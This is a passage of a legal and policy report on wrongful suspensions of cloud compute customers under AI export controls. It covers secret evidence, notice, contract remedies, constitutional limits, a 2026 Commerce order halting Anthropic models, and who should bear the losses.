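The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and Cornelißen expects it to do so in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The two institutions can only settle the final text after that. Extending the 2019 rules to cloud infrastructure would go against the current move to remove them.

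### When the evidence is secret

Some suspensions will be based on evidence the customer cannot see, such as an intelligence report that a company's listed shareholders are fronts. Governments have dealt with secret evidence for decades, and three of their methods suggest what an appeal can still offer the customer.

The first comes from the US Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which takes complaints from people whom airlines have delayed or refused to board. Many of them only share a name with someone on a watchlist. The programme gives travellers a redress number to enter when they book, so that the next check can distinguish them from the listed person. A similar number would have kept Maria Lopes, the translation company director with a money launderer's name, from failing the same check at every data centre she approached.

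The programme used to do much less for people who really were on the No Fly List, and would neither confirm nor deny that they were on it. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, applying the *Mathews* factors, held that this violated the rights of 13 citizens and permanent residents. A few months later the government told seven of them that they were not on the list. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents who are denied boarding because of the list can learn that they are on it, ask for the reasons, and reply. The government gives the reasons in an unclassified summary where possible. An appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019, although the government can still withhold part of the evidence and holds no live hearing. The equivalent for a compute customer would be to learn at least which rule is at issue and which owner the provider suspects, even if the source stays secret.

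The second method comes from the EU's courts. In October 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as far as it concerned him, but left it in place for three months so the EU could fix the procedure. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze assets without warning, because a warning would let the owner move the money, but they required the EU to give its reasons as soon as possible afterward.

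The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. In 2013 the Court ruled for him a second time. It found most of the reasons specific enough to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them. The Court also said that an authority relying on secret material must show it to the judges, who decide whether secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, the judges must ignore it. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list, eleven years after adding him. The principles are good ones for compute, but few companies could wait eleven years for their servers.

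Britain has tried a third method since 1997. The government shows secret evidence to a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, who argues for the person affected. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, they normally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. As a result, an advocate who reads that a company's director met a Chinese official in Vienna in March may have no way to find out that the director was in hospital at the time. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that a person under a control order, which restricts the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

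US courts have reached a comparable position for a business. In 2012, President Obama ordered the Ralls Corporation, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a naval training area in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before issuing the order, but did not require the government to reveal anything classified.

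In all these models, a public body holds the secret evidence and a judge or official can look at it. A cloud provider may have neither the evidence nor anyone who can see it. If the government tells a data centre to cut off a customer without saying why, the data centre's own reviewer can check only that the order is genuine and names the right company. The customer needs an appeal to the authority that holds the evidence, and the provider should tell the customer which authority that is unless the law forbids it. In most ownership cases, though, the evidence will be a commercial database or a company register, which there is no good reason to keep secret.

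### What notice gives away

Security officials have a serious objection to these requirements. A warning gives a violator time to finish the job, copy the results elsewhere, delete records or move to another provider under a new name. Giving reasons also reveals what exposed the violator. A government that has waited months for evidence of a hidden Chinese parent company may lose its case within hours of a data centre's warning.

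How much a violator gains in a few hours depends on what the chips are for. At 40% utilisation, 800 H100s perform about this many operations in an hour:

800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21

That is a tiny fraction of a training run of 10^26 operations, so a six-hour delay makes almost no difference to a run that size. But six hours might be all a violator needs to adapt a capable model that someone else trained, and a violator whose run is about to end needs less time.

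Copying a model is even faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be copied in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the customer has an hour to respond to a notice, a thief has enough time to copy the model, the most valuable thing on the servers.

The provider can take away much of this advantage without switching off the customer's product. It can refuse requests for new chips and save its own records before it sends the notice. It can also limit outgoing traffic. At 100 megabits a second, the same two terabytes would take 44 hours to send, while a product that sends its users short answers or small tables of figures may still work. The customer keeps read-only access to its documents and logs, within the same traffic limit. The customer could also agree to pause all training during the review, and the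 provider could check this from power readings.

Even with these measures, someone can copy out a small model without exceeding the traffic limit, and the limit may hurt a company that delivers video as much as a suspension would. The measures also can't stop an attack in progress, or a running model that is helping people make weapons. In those cases the provider should stop the chips first and explain afterwards, as the EU's judges allowed for frozen assets.

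An emergency suspension should end automatically unless someone renews it. In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. It can be extended once for the same length, or for longer if the other side agrees. Fourteen days is too long for a company whose product is offline, so a provider's suspension might last 24 hours unless a second person, who has heard from the customer, agrees to extend it. The provider could still act on a strong suspicion, but would have to review the case before the damage grows.

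### Eight hundred chips

Suppose a firm in Warsaw predicts which medicines pharmacies are about to run out of. It rents 800 H100s from a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, for about $4,000 an hour. Their combined performance is about 12.6 million TPP, just above the November rule's threshold of 12 million. A Dutch holding company owns 60% of the firm. The data centre's software flags the firm because an ownership database lists a manufacturer in Shenzhen as the holding company's owner.

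The Dutch share register looks the same in the innocent and guilty versions. In the innocent version, the manufacturer sold the holding company to its Dutch managers four months ago and the database is out of date. In the guilty version, the sale is a sham, and the managers hold the shares for the manufacturer under a private agreement.

The table compares two ways of handling the flag. The times are invented, but the delays in the middle column are shorter than those Raisup faced.

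| Hours after the flag | Suspend first | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider stops all the chips, locks the account and cites a breach of its export terms | The provider cuts the firm to 750 chips, refuses new ones, limits outgoing traffic and saves its records. It names the Shenzhen manufacturer and asks for proof of ownership |
| 1 | Pharmacies stop receiving forecasts, and the firm finds the notice | The firm's finance director calls the lawyer who handled the sale |
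| 3 | The firm appeals, without knowing which owner is in doubt. Its records are on the locked servers | The firm sends the share register and the sale contract |
| 4 | The appeal waits in a queue | A reviewer who has not seen the software's verdict reads the file and calls the firm |
| 6 | The appeal is still waiting | The reviewer decides |
| 24 | A reviewer asks for the share register | |
| 30 | The provider reverses the suspension | |
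| 38 | The firm's service works again | |

Cutting the firm to 750 chips brings it down to about 11.9 million TPP, below the threshold. But if the rule counts all covered companies together, the provider takes a legal risk by waiting even six hours.

If the innocent firm loses $20,000 for every hour offline, and proportionately less when it loses only some of its chips, the first approach costs it $760,000 for 38 hours offline. Under the second, it works for six hours with about 6% fewer chips, which costs it around $7,500, and it never has to tell the pharmacies that anyone suspected it.

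Unless the provider suspends it first, the guilty firm gets six more hours on 750 chips, enough for about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. With traffic limited to 100 megabits a second, it can also copy out about 270 gigabytes. That is less than a seventh of a trillion-parameter model, but enough for all of a model with 100 billion parameters.

Whether to review or suspend first depends on how likely the firm is to be guilty and how much damage it could do in those six hours. In the earlier illustration, 48% of flags on large customers were right, so reviewing first saves innocent firms an average of 0.52 × $752,500, or about $391,000 per flag. That makes it the better policy unless a guilty firm would do more than about $815,000 of damage in the six hours ($391,000 ÷ 0.48). If the evidence makes guilt 90% likely, the break-even falls to about $84,000, and many providers would reasonably suspend at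 once.

After the first day, the outcome depends more on the reviewer's questions than on the order of events. A reviewer who looks only at the share register will clear the guilty firm under either approach. Asking who paid for the holding company, and asking to see the bank transfer, has a good chance of exposing the sham, and the innocent managers can answer in minutes. The provider could ask the same question of every customer whose ownership changed recently.

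The timetable also depends on when people are awake. A flag at 3 p.m. in Johor reaches Warsaw at 8 a.m. in winter, when the firm can respond, but the data centre then needs a reviewer who works until 9 p.m. A flag at 9 a.m. in Johor reaches Warsaw at 2 a.m., and the firm's staff may be asleep for most of the six hours. Large customers could name a contact who answers at night, and the provider could start the clock when that person replies. The provider would need to limit the wait to perhaps 12 hours, because a guilty firm would have good reason not to reply.

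## Who answers for a wrongful cut-off

A customer that wins its appeal gets its servers back, but usually not the money it lost while they were off. To recover that money, the Warsaw firm with 800 chips would have to sue at least one of three parties, all of which have good defences: the data centre, the company whose database named the wrong owner, or the US government, whose export rule made the data centre cautious.

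### The provider's contract

Cloud contracts generally let a provider suspend a customer on suspicion. AWS's standard online terms in 2025 let it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. Because the clause depends on what AWS determined, a mistaken suspension is not necessarily a breach of contract. Google Cloud's terms that year gave a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules, but Google could suspend immediately if it reasonably believed the law required it to. Google promised to explain an immediate suspension if the customer asked, unless the law forbade it.

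The social network Parler sued AWS in January 2021 after AWS cut it off over violent posts. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. A federal judge in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service, because another clause let AWS act immediately. An innocent customer would have a stronger case than Parler, which did host such posts, but would face the same clause.

Even a customer that proves a breach may recover little. Both companies' standard terms excluded lost profits and capped most other liability at roughly the fees of the previous 12 months. For downtime, the normal remedy was a service credit, a discount on future bills. Google's credit for rented servers was 25% of the month's charge if they ran for less than 99% of the month but at least 95%. Eight hours offline, the length of Railway's outage, is enough to reach that band in a 30-day month:

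1 − (8 ÷ 720) ≈ 98.9%

Suppose the data centre in Johor had copied Google's terms. The table compares the Warsaw firm with a small software company that spends $10,000 a month on servers and loses $3,000 for each hour offline.

| | Warsaw firm | Small software company |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | $2.88 million | $10,000 |
| Income lost in eight hours | $160,000 | $24,000 |
| Fees for those eight hours | $32,000 | $111 |
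| 25% service credit | $720,000 | $2,500 |
| Liability cap (12 months' fees) | about $35 million | $120,000 |

The credit depends on the customer's bill, not its losses. The Warsaw firm would receive more than four times what it lost, though only as a discount, while the small company would get about a tenth of its loss. Neither comes near the liability cap, so a higher cap would not help them. They would need a contract that covered lost profits, which a very large customer may be able to negotiate.

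They would also have to show that a suspension counts as downtime. Google excluded outages that resulted from abuse or other breaches of the contract, so an innocent customer could argue for the credit. AWS excluded any period of suspension and continued to charge fees during it. Under AWS's terms, the innocent Warsaw firm would probably get nothing and owe $32,000 for eight hours when it could not use the chips.

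Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that exclude a company's liability. English law lets a judge strike out an unreasonable one in a company's standard contract, and German law is stricter. Many American states won't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence. But the contract usually specifies which law applies, and a careful provider can show that it relied on a reputable database.

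The pharmacies that lost their forecasts are in an even weaker position, because they have no contract with the data centre. English and American courts rarely make one business pay for another's purely financial losses when the only complaint is carelessness.

### The company that supplied the wrong owner

The Warsaw firm has no contract with the database company either. It could sue for defamation, as the Vermont builder Greenmoss did after the credit reporting company Dun & Bradstreet told five clients that Greenmoss had filed for bankruptcy. A teenage employee of Dun & Bradstreet had mistaken a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy for the builder's own. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand in 1985. A false report of bankruptcy damages a company's reputation. It is much less clear that naming the wrong parent company damages it too, even if the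 effect on the customer is worse.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

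In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to.

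A data centre that suspends every customer whose database entry shows a Chinese parent relies on the database at least as heavily. By the Court's reasoning, the database company would have made the decision. In 2025 the Court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

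But only natural persons have these rights, so a freelance researcher in Lyon who rents chips in her own name could use them, while the Warsaw firm could not. The answer is less clear for Maria Lopes, the director who shares her name with a money launderer. The data centre processed her personal data but turned away her company, and a court would have to decide whether that affected her significantly enough. Article 22 also doesn't apply, at least to the data centre, if an employee genuinely reviews the flag, even if he reaches the wrong answer.

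### When a private decision counts as the government's

The US Constitution restricts the government, so a customer with a constitutional complaint against a private provider must first show that the provider's act counts as the government's. Lawyers call this the state-action requirement.

In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), an electricity company in York, Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's power without the notice and hearing she said she was due. The state licensed and closely regulated the company and had its disconnection rules on file, but the Supreme Court held that the decision was the company's own because the state had not ordered it. A private company can become a state actor if it performs a function that traditionally only governments perform, if the government compels the particular act, or if the two act jointly. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*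 (2019) confirmed that these exceptions are narrow. The Court found, by five votes to four, that a private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels was not a state actor.

Under the November rule on renting chips abroad, most wrongful suspensions will look like Jackson's, because the data centre decides whether its customer is a covered company. If the data centre misreads a share register, the government has not compelled that mistake. The customer would have a stronger case if the Commerce Department sent the data centre a letter naming the customer, because the government would then have required that cut-off.

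Officials can also pressure companies without issuing an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a government cannot coerce private companies into punishing speech on its behalf, and let the claim proceed. The following year, an appeals court gave the regulator immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. *Vullo* would help a customer cut off for criticising the government, but not one cut off because of who owns it.

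The legal scholar Rory Van Loo explains in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) why so many decisions fall on the private side of this line. American regulators increasingly make large firms police other businesses. They have required Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, and banks to audit the call centres they hire. The large firm writes a right to inspect into its contracts and must act on violations it finds. To the business being policed, this looks like an ordinary contract dispute with a more powerful company, even though the rule came from a regulator. Van Loo sees benefits in this arrangement, since a firm may know more about its partners than a regulator can, but argues that the arrangement needs new forms of public accountability.

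### Monitoring and the Fourth Amendment

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how providers look for violations before a cut-off. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government. It doesn't apply to a provider that searches for its own reasons, but a provider that searches mainly to help the government can become a government agent.

In cases about child abuse images, courts have generally held that Google, Microsoft and Facebook were not government agents when they scanned users' files, because the law required them only to report images they found, and they had business reasons to look. Lu concludes that cloud providers would not have been government agents under the 2024 proposal either, since it required them to report training runs they already knew about. But if a new law made providers inspect the models their customers train, they would find it hard to argue that they had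 chosen to search.

A customer's right to privacy depends on what the provider looks at. Billing totals probably have no protection, like the numbers a telephone user dials, because the customer has given them to the company in the ordinary course of business. Lu argues that encrypted models and training data are probably protected, though no court has settled this. Some scholars disagree, including Orin Kerr, who argued in 2001 that encryption only makes a message hard to understand and does not create a right to keep it private. Courts also disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms of service counts as consent.

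Two federal appeals courts have ruled that the police need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but nobody at the company opened. Two others have allowed the police to open such files without one. Where the first two rulings apply, prosecutors may be unable to use evidence from flags that a provider sent to the government without review, so officials have a reason to want a human check first.

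Lu also considers the First Amendment, under which a provider could object to speaking for the government. A duty to report how many chips a customer used would probably survive, because it is factual and imposes little burden. A duty to judge whether a model could help hackers is more doubtful, because it requires an opinion. Lu thinks a duty to build a way around customers' encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because code can be speech and providers have publicly promised privacy. This is her most contestable claim, since several scholars regard such software as purely functional and courts often defer to the government on national security.

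These arguments would protect customers from intrusive monitoring better than from a mistaken suspension. An ownership check needs share registers and usage totals, which are the kinds of information Lu thinks the government can ask for. The Fourth Amendment would matter more if a data centre had to open a customer's files to confirm that the customer was running an exempt recommender system. Even then, the usual remedy is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, which would not restore the customer's service.

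### Suing over an export control

A customer that traces its suspension to the Commerce Department faces another obstacle, the exemption that let Commerce issue the November rule without prior comment. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts almost everything Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, under which a court could set aside an unreasonable decision. Civil penalties are one of the few exceptions, so a company that Commerce wants to fine is entitled to a formal hearing, but one that loses access to chips because Commerce refuses a licence is not.

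Courts can still hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, confirmed this in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Justia, 2022). Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The mill argued that the law did not allow a listing on that ground, but it failed to win a preliminary injunction. To win such a claim, a company must show that the agency plainly broke a clear and specific command in the statute. An ordinary factual mistake, such as confusing two companies with similar names, would rarely meet that test.

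In 2018 FedEx paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had shipped restricted goods to France and Pakistan without licences, according to a court opinion on Justia. It sued the next year, claiming that the export rules exceeded the Commerce Department's powers and violated due process by making carriers answer for the contents of packages they could not realistically check. Cloud providers might recognise that argument. The trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. *Contrary to National Security*, an article on the Entity List, finds that such challengers have struggled, although they can still claim that an agency violated due process or exceeded its powers. Foreign companies often cannot make the due process claim.

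A listed company can also ask to be removed by writing to a committee of officials from Commerce and the State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it. If the committee refuses, the company cannot appeal within Commerce. This process does not help the Warsaw firm, which has a database entry and a nervous cloud provider but is not on a list.

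### The June 2026 order

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the government's dealings with leading AI companies as a de facto licensing system whose terms it had not published by October. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework, which they call voluntary, in early August. Developers could not look up which models it covered. The government had shown its power over these companies most clearly in June, through a private letter.

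On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

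Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, published by Just Security, explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. The ordinary letters are closer to a wrongful suspension because they concern a named customer, who may find only that a supplier has stopped delivering.

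The government's legal authority was uncertain. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the release is treated as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a question with an AI model is such a release, because the user never receives the model. Export officials had written in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough to count as a release. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, though the order applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese.

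The government could argue that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because users can ask it millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's framework plausible and suggested that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

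The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. No neutral body decided who was right before the models went offline. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risks itself. Kessler also said that such letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from other departments.

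Anthropic negotiated over the letter instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Legion, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian developers who relied on the models. On 23 June it asked a court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It did not sue Anthropic, which had only obeyed the order. A week later, Commerce wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable gradually from 1 July, while Mythos returned only for US organisations at first (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

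The dispute lasted 18 days, which is short for a lawsuit but very long for a business that can't operate. Senior officials listened to Anthropic, and the government wanted to use its product. A mid-sized customer of a data centre has neither advantage, so a similar mistake would probably last longer. The order may still have been justified, but outsiders cannot tell because the government has not published its evidence.

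Anthropic won a constitutional claim in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In late August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that this was illegal punishment for criticising the government and found no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling took about six months, and the government was expected to fight it. Anthropic also had strong public evidence of the government's motive, which most wrongly suspended customers lack.

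### Who should pay

Under current law, the innocent customer bears most of the losses from a wrongful suspension. Legislators could shift those losses to the provider or the government, and either choice would change how readily providers suspend accounts.

Suppose a data centre loses $200,000 in profit if it suspends an innocent customer, and can expect to lose $20 million in penalties and chip supplies if it serves a violator. The customer loses $760,000, as the Warsaw firm did in 38 hours offline. Counting only its own losses, the data centre will suspend when the chance of a violation exceeds:

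0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 20) ≈ 1%

The next table applies the same formula to several designs, assuming that protection from penalties would cut the expected cost of serving a violator to $1 million.

| Design | Provider suspends when the chance of a violation exceeds |
|---|---|
| Customers cannot sue over a careful suspension | 1% |
| The government compensates the customer | 1% |
| The provider compensates the customer | 4.6% |
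| The provider avoids most penalties if it checked carefully | 17% |
| The provider compensates the customer and avoids most penalties | 49% |

A safe harbour for careful over-enforcement, in the first row, changes little because contracts already protect providers from most claims. Penalties already push providers towards caution, and a safe harbour would add to that pressure, as banks' protection does when they report customers. It would be more useful if providers had to meet conditions to get it. Under US copyright law, a website that removes a user's file after a complaint is protected from the user's lawsuit only if it notifies the user and, when the user objects, normally restores the file within 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. A compute law could offer the same protection to providers that give reasons, keep the evidence and meet a deadline for review. Providers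 would then have a financial reason to run a fair appeal, even if they still suspended too readily.

Compensation raises the threshold, but only slightly when penalties are so high. Whether a 4.6% threshold is too low depends on how much damage a violator would cause. If the $20 million penalty matches the public damage, 4.6% is about right, and lowering the penalty in addition to requiring compensation would let too many violators through. If the penalty far exceeds the damage, because a data centre could lose its whole business over one modest breach, a safe harbour for honest failures to catch violations makes more sense. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a similar safe harbour in 2024.

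Compensation would also encourage providers to use milder measures. Cutting the Warsaw firm to 750 chips for six hours cost the firm $7,500, so a provider that had to pay for such losses would usually prefer that to a full suspension. But providers could also avoid paying by refusing doubtful customers, who would be owed nothing if they had never had an account. A law that covered only suspensions might therefore lead to fewer suspensions and more refusals. Small providers could struggle to pay compensation and would need insurance.

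The legislature would have to decide whether the provider pays for every wrongful suspension or only for careless ones. Under a carelessness test, the Warsaw firm would get nothing if the provider had relied on a reputable database. Paying for every mistake is simpler and gives providers a reason to buy better data, but it charges them for errors they could not have avoided. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines. The EU's 2004 regulation gives passengers €250 to €600 if an airline refuses to board them against their will, but not if it had reasonable grounds such as security or inadequate travel documents. A similar exception for compute providers would rule out compensation in almost every case considered here.

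If the government ordered the cut-off, it seems fairer for the government to pay, because the provider had no choice. American law already applies this principle in private disputes. A company that wants a court to freeze a rival's business before trial must normally put up money to cover the rival's losses if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt from that requirement. The main law that lets people sue it for negligence also excludes discretionary decisions, which probably include most export controls.

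Indemnity leaves the provider's own threshold at 1%, so it should not cover suspensions the provider chose to make. Otherwise a provider could suspend anyone at public expense. The main purpose of indemnity would be to make officials more careful before they send a letter. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson has argued that governments respond to political incentives rather than financial ones, so an agency whose losses come out of the general budget may not change its behaviour. Charging the payments to the agency's own budget would give it more reason to care, although an agency short of money might then hesitate to stop a real violator.

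Someone would also have to rule that the customer was innocent, perhaps on secret evidence. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have Congress create an agency to review restrictions on AI models. The government would have to prove its case, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. A company losing $20,000 an hour may benefit more from an order that expires automatically than from a right to damages several years later.

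## How much error enforcement can carry and stay legitimate

Even a provider with a good appeal process will sometimes suspend an innocent customer. How many of these mistakes an enforcement system can make and still be legitimate depends on how much harm they do, who suffers it, and whether the people subject to the system have good reason to accept it.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

Social scientists call an authority legitimate when people believe they ought to obey it. Lawyers and philosophers usually call it legitimate when it is justified in using its power, whatever people believe. Customers might accept a pointless rule because a data centre's staff are courteous, and a customer who broke a sensible rule may never accept a correct suspension.

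In the best-known research on acceptance, *What Is Procedural Justice?*, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. The fairness of the procedure strongly influenced how satisfied they were with the outcome and what they thought of the authorities. Their idea of fairness included honesty, lack of bias, and a chance to give their side and get errors corrected.

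These interviews were part of a larger study in Chicago, which Tyler described in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. He surveyed 1,575 residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after he controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Fair treatment affected how legitimate they thought the authorities were, separately from whether they had won or lost. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, identify two attitudes behind compliance, trust in the authorities and a sense of obligation to obey them.

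Tyler studied individuals who reported their own behaviour, whereas a company may simply weigh the penalty against the profit. A polite notice will not stop a smuggler. But ownership checks depend on honest customers, who hold the share registers and know who their investors are. If they expect to lose their servers for mentioning a small Chinese investor, they have a reason to say less or rent elsewhere, and the provider will find it harder to tell them from those breaking the rules.

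*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, is the most useful work on whether the power is justified. She argues that automated decisions weaken hearings, because people get poor notice and officials tend to assume the computer is right. Programmers also change rules when they turn them into code, and the public and the courts cannot review the changes. In one of her examples, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system.

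Citron also finds a flaw in the *Mathews* test, which weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its value. Finding out why a computer system makes a mistake has a high fixed cost, but the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose it costs $100,000 to discover that an ownership database ignores individual founders. That looks excessive if one start-up lost $30,000, but if the same fault hits 50 start-ups, the repair saves $1.5 million. Citron proposes borrowing from inquisitorial legal systems, in which officials investigate for themselves instead of relying on the two sides. She was writing about government agencies, but a data centre that waits for each customer to appeal will also miss the shared cause.

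### Checking only a few very large customers

Egan and Heim, like Heim and colleagues, want close checks only on companies able to develop the most capable models. This reduces mistakes because few innocent customers are checked, and those few have compliance staff. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also protect individuals more than companies, so a scheme limited to large companies raises fewer legal problems. Heim and colleagues would monitor risky work continuously and use spot checks elsewhere.

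Dangerous work can also happen below the compute threshold. Egan and Heim accept that some less advanced models that need little computing power already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They argue that monitoring every model would burden developers and produce more information than anyone could use, so they would leave these models to other safeguards, which is reasonable as long as those safeguards exist.

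Keeping the scheme narrow may be harder. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s already applies to companies far smaller than the dozen or so the early proposals were meant to cover. The argument that few customers are affected gets weaker each time the threshold falls or more companies grow past it.

### When a missed violator could be catastrophic

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require official approval for runs above 10^22, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI that is much smarter than people to cause human extinction if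 anyone builds it with current methods.

They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, so they would set the limits low.

These limits would reach many ordinary companies. At 40% utilisation, the Warsaw firm's 800 chips perform about 3.2 × 10^17 operations per second:

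10^22 ÷ (3.2 × 10^17) ≈ 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours

10^24 ÷ (3.2 × 10^17) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

The firm would need approval for any training run that used all its chips for more than nine hours, but it could keep running its existing models.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They do not argue for cutting off innocent customers. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements, notes that complete shutdown remains a reliable option when monitoring leaves doubt about a facility. If the doubt is unfounded, a shutdown would cut off every legitimate user of that facility.

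This reasoning is strongest when the suspected activity could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. It is a much weaker justification for suspending a company that predicts medicine shortages when the suspension results from a database listing the wrong parent company. A low limit on training runs also doesn't require a low standard of proof for deciding who has exceeded it.

False alarms also harm security. In the earlier example, a check on a million customers flagged 10,045 to find 45 violators. If each flag takes two hours to review, that is about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 people, and the violators keep their chips until their cases are reviewed. *How to Catch a GPU* makes the related point that reliable checks on what chips are doing let permitted work continue. Security advocates therefore have reason to want accurate tests, even if they care more about catching violators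 than about protecting innocent customers.

### What the infrastructure industry wants

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) wanted narrower duties and clear safe harbours because it expected the 2024 proposal to cause over-enforcement. Providers would refuse some people who live under repressive governments and have good reasons to hide their identities. Most of the Coalition's members are small or medium-sized, and one estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering and more than $1 million to set up identity checks.

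The Coalition would exempt services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as American based on an American internet address, and could accept a foreign individual's stated identity unless it had specific reasons to doubt it. If a foreign company did not name its owners, the provider would only need to make two good-faith requests around sign-up and further requests each year.

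These rules would spare many honest customers with untidy paperwork, but they would be easy to evade. Anyone can get an American internet address by routing traffic through an American server, and the owner of a front company could ignore two emails. To qualify, a provider would also need policies or contracts that let it suspend a customer it had reason to believe was breaking the law or its usage rules, and such clauses make wrongful suspensions hard to challenge. The Coalition asked for an appeal process for providers that lose an exemption, but none of its proposed safe harbours requires one for customers.

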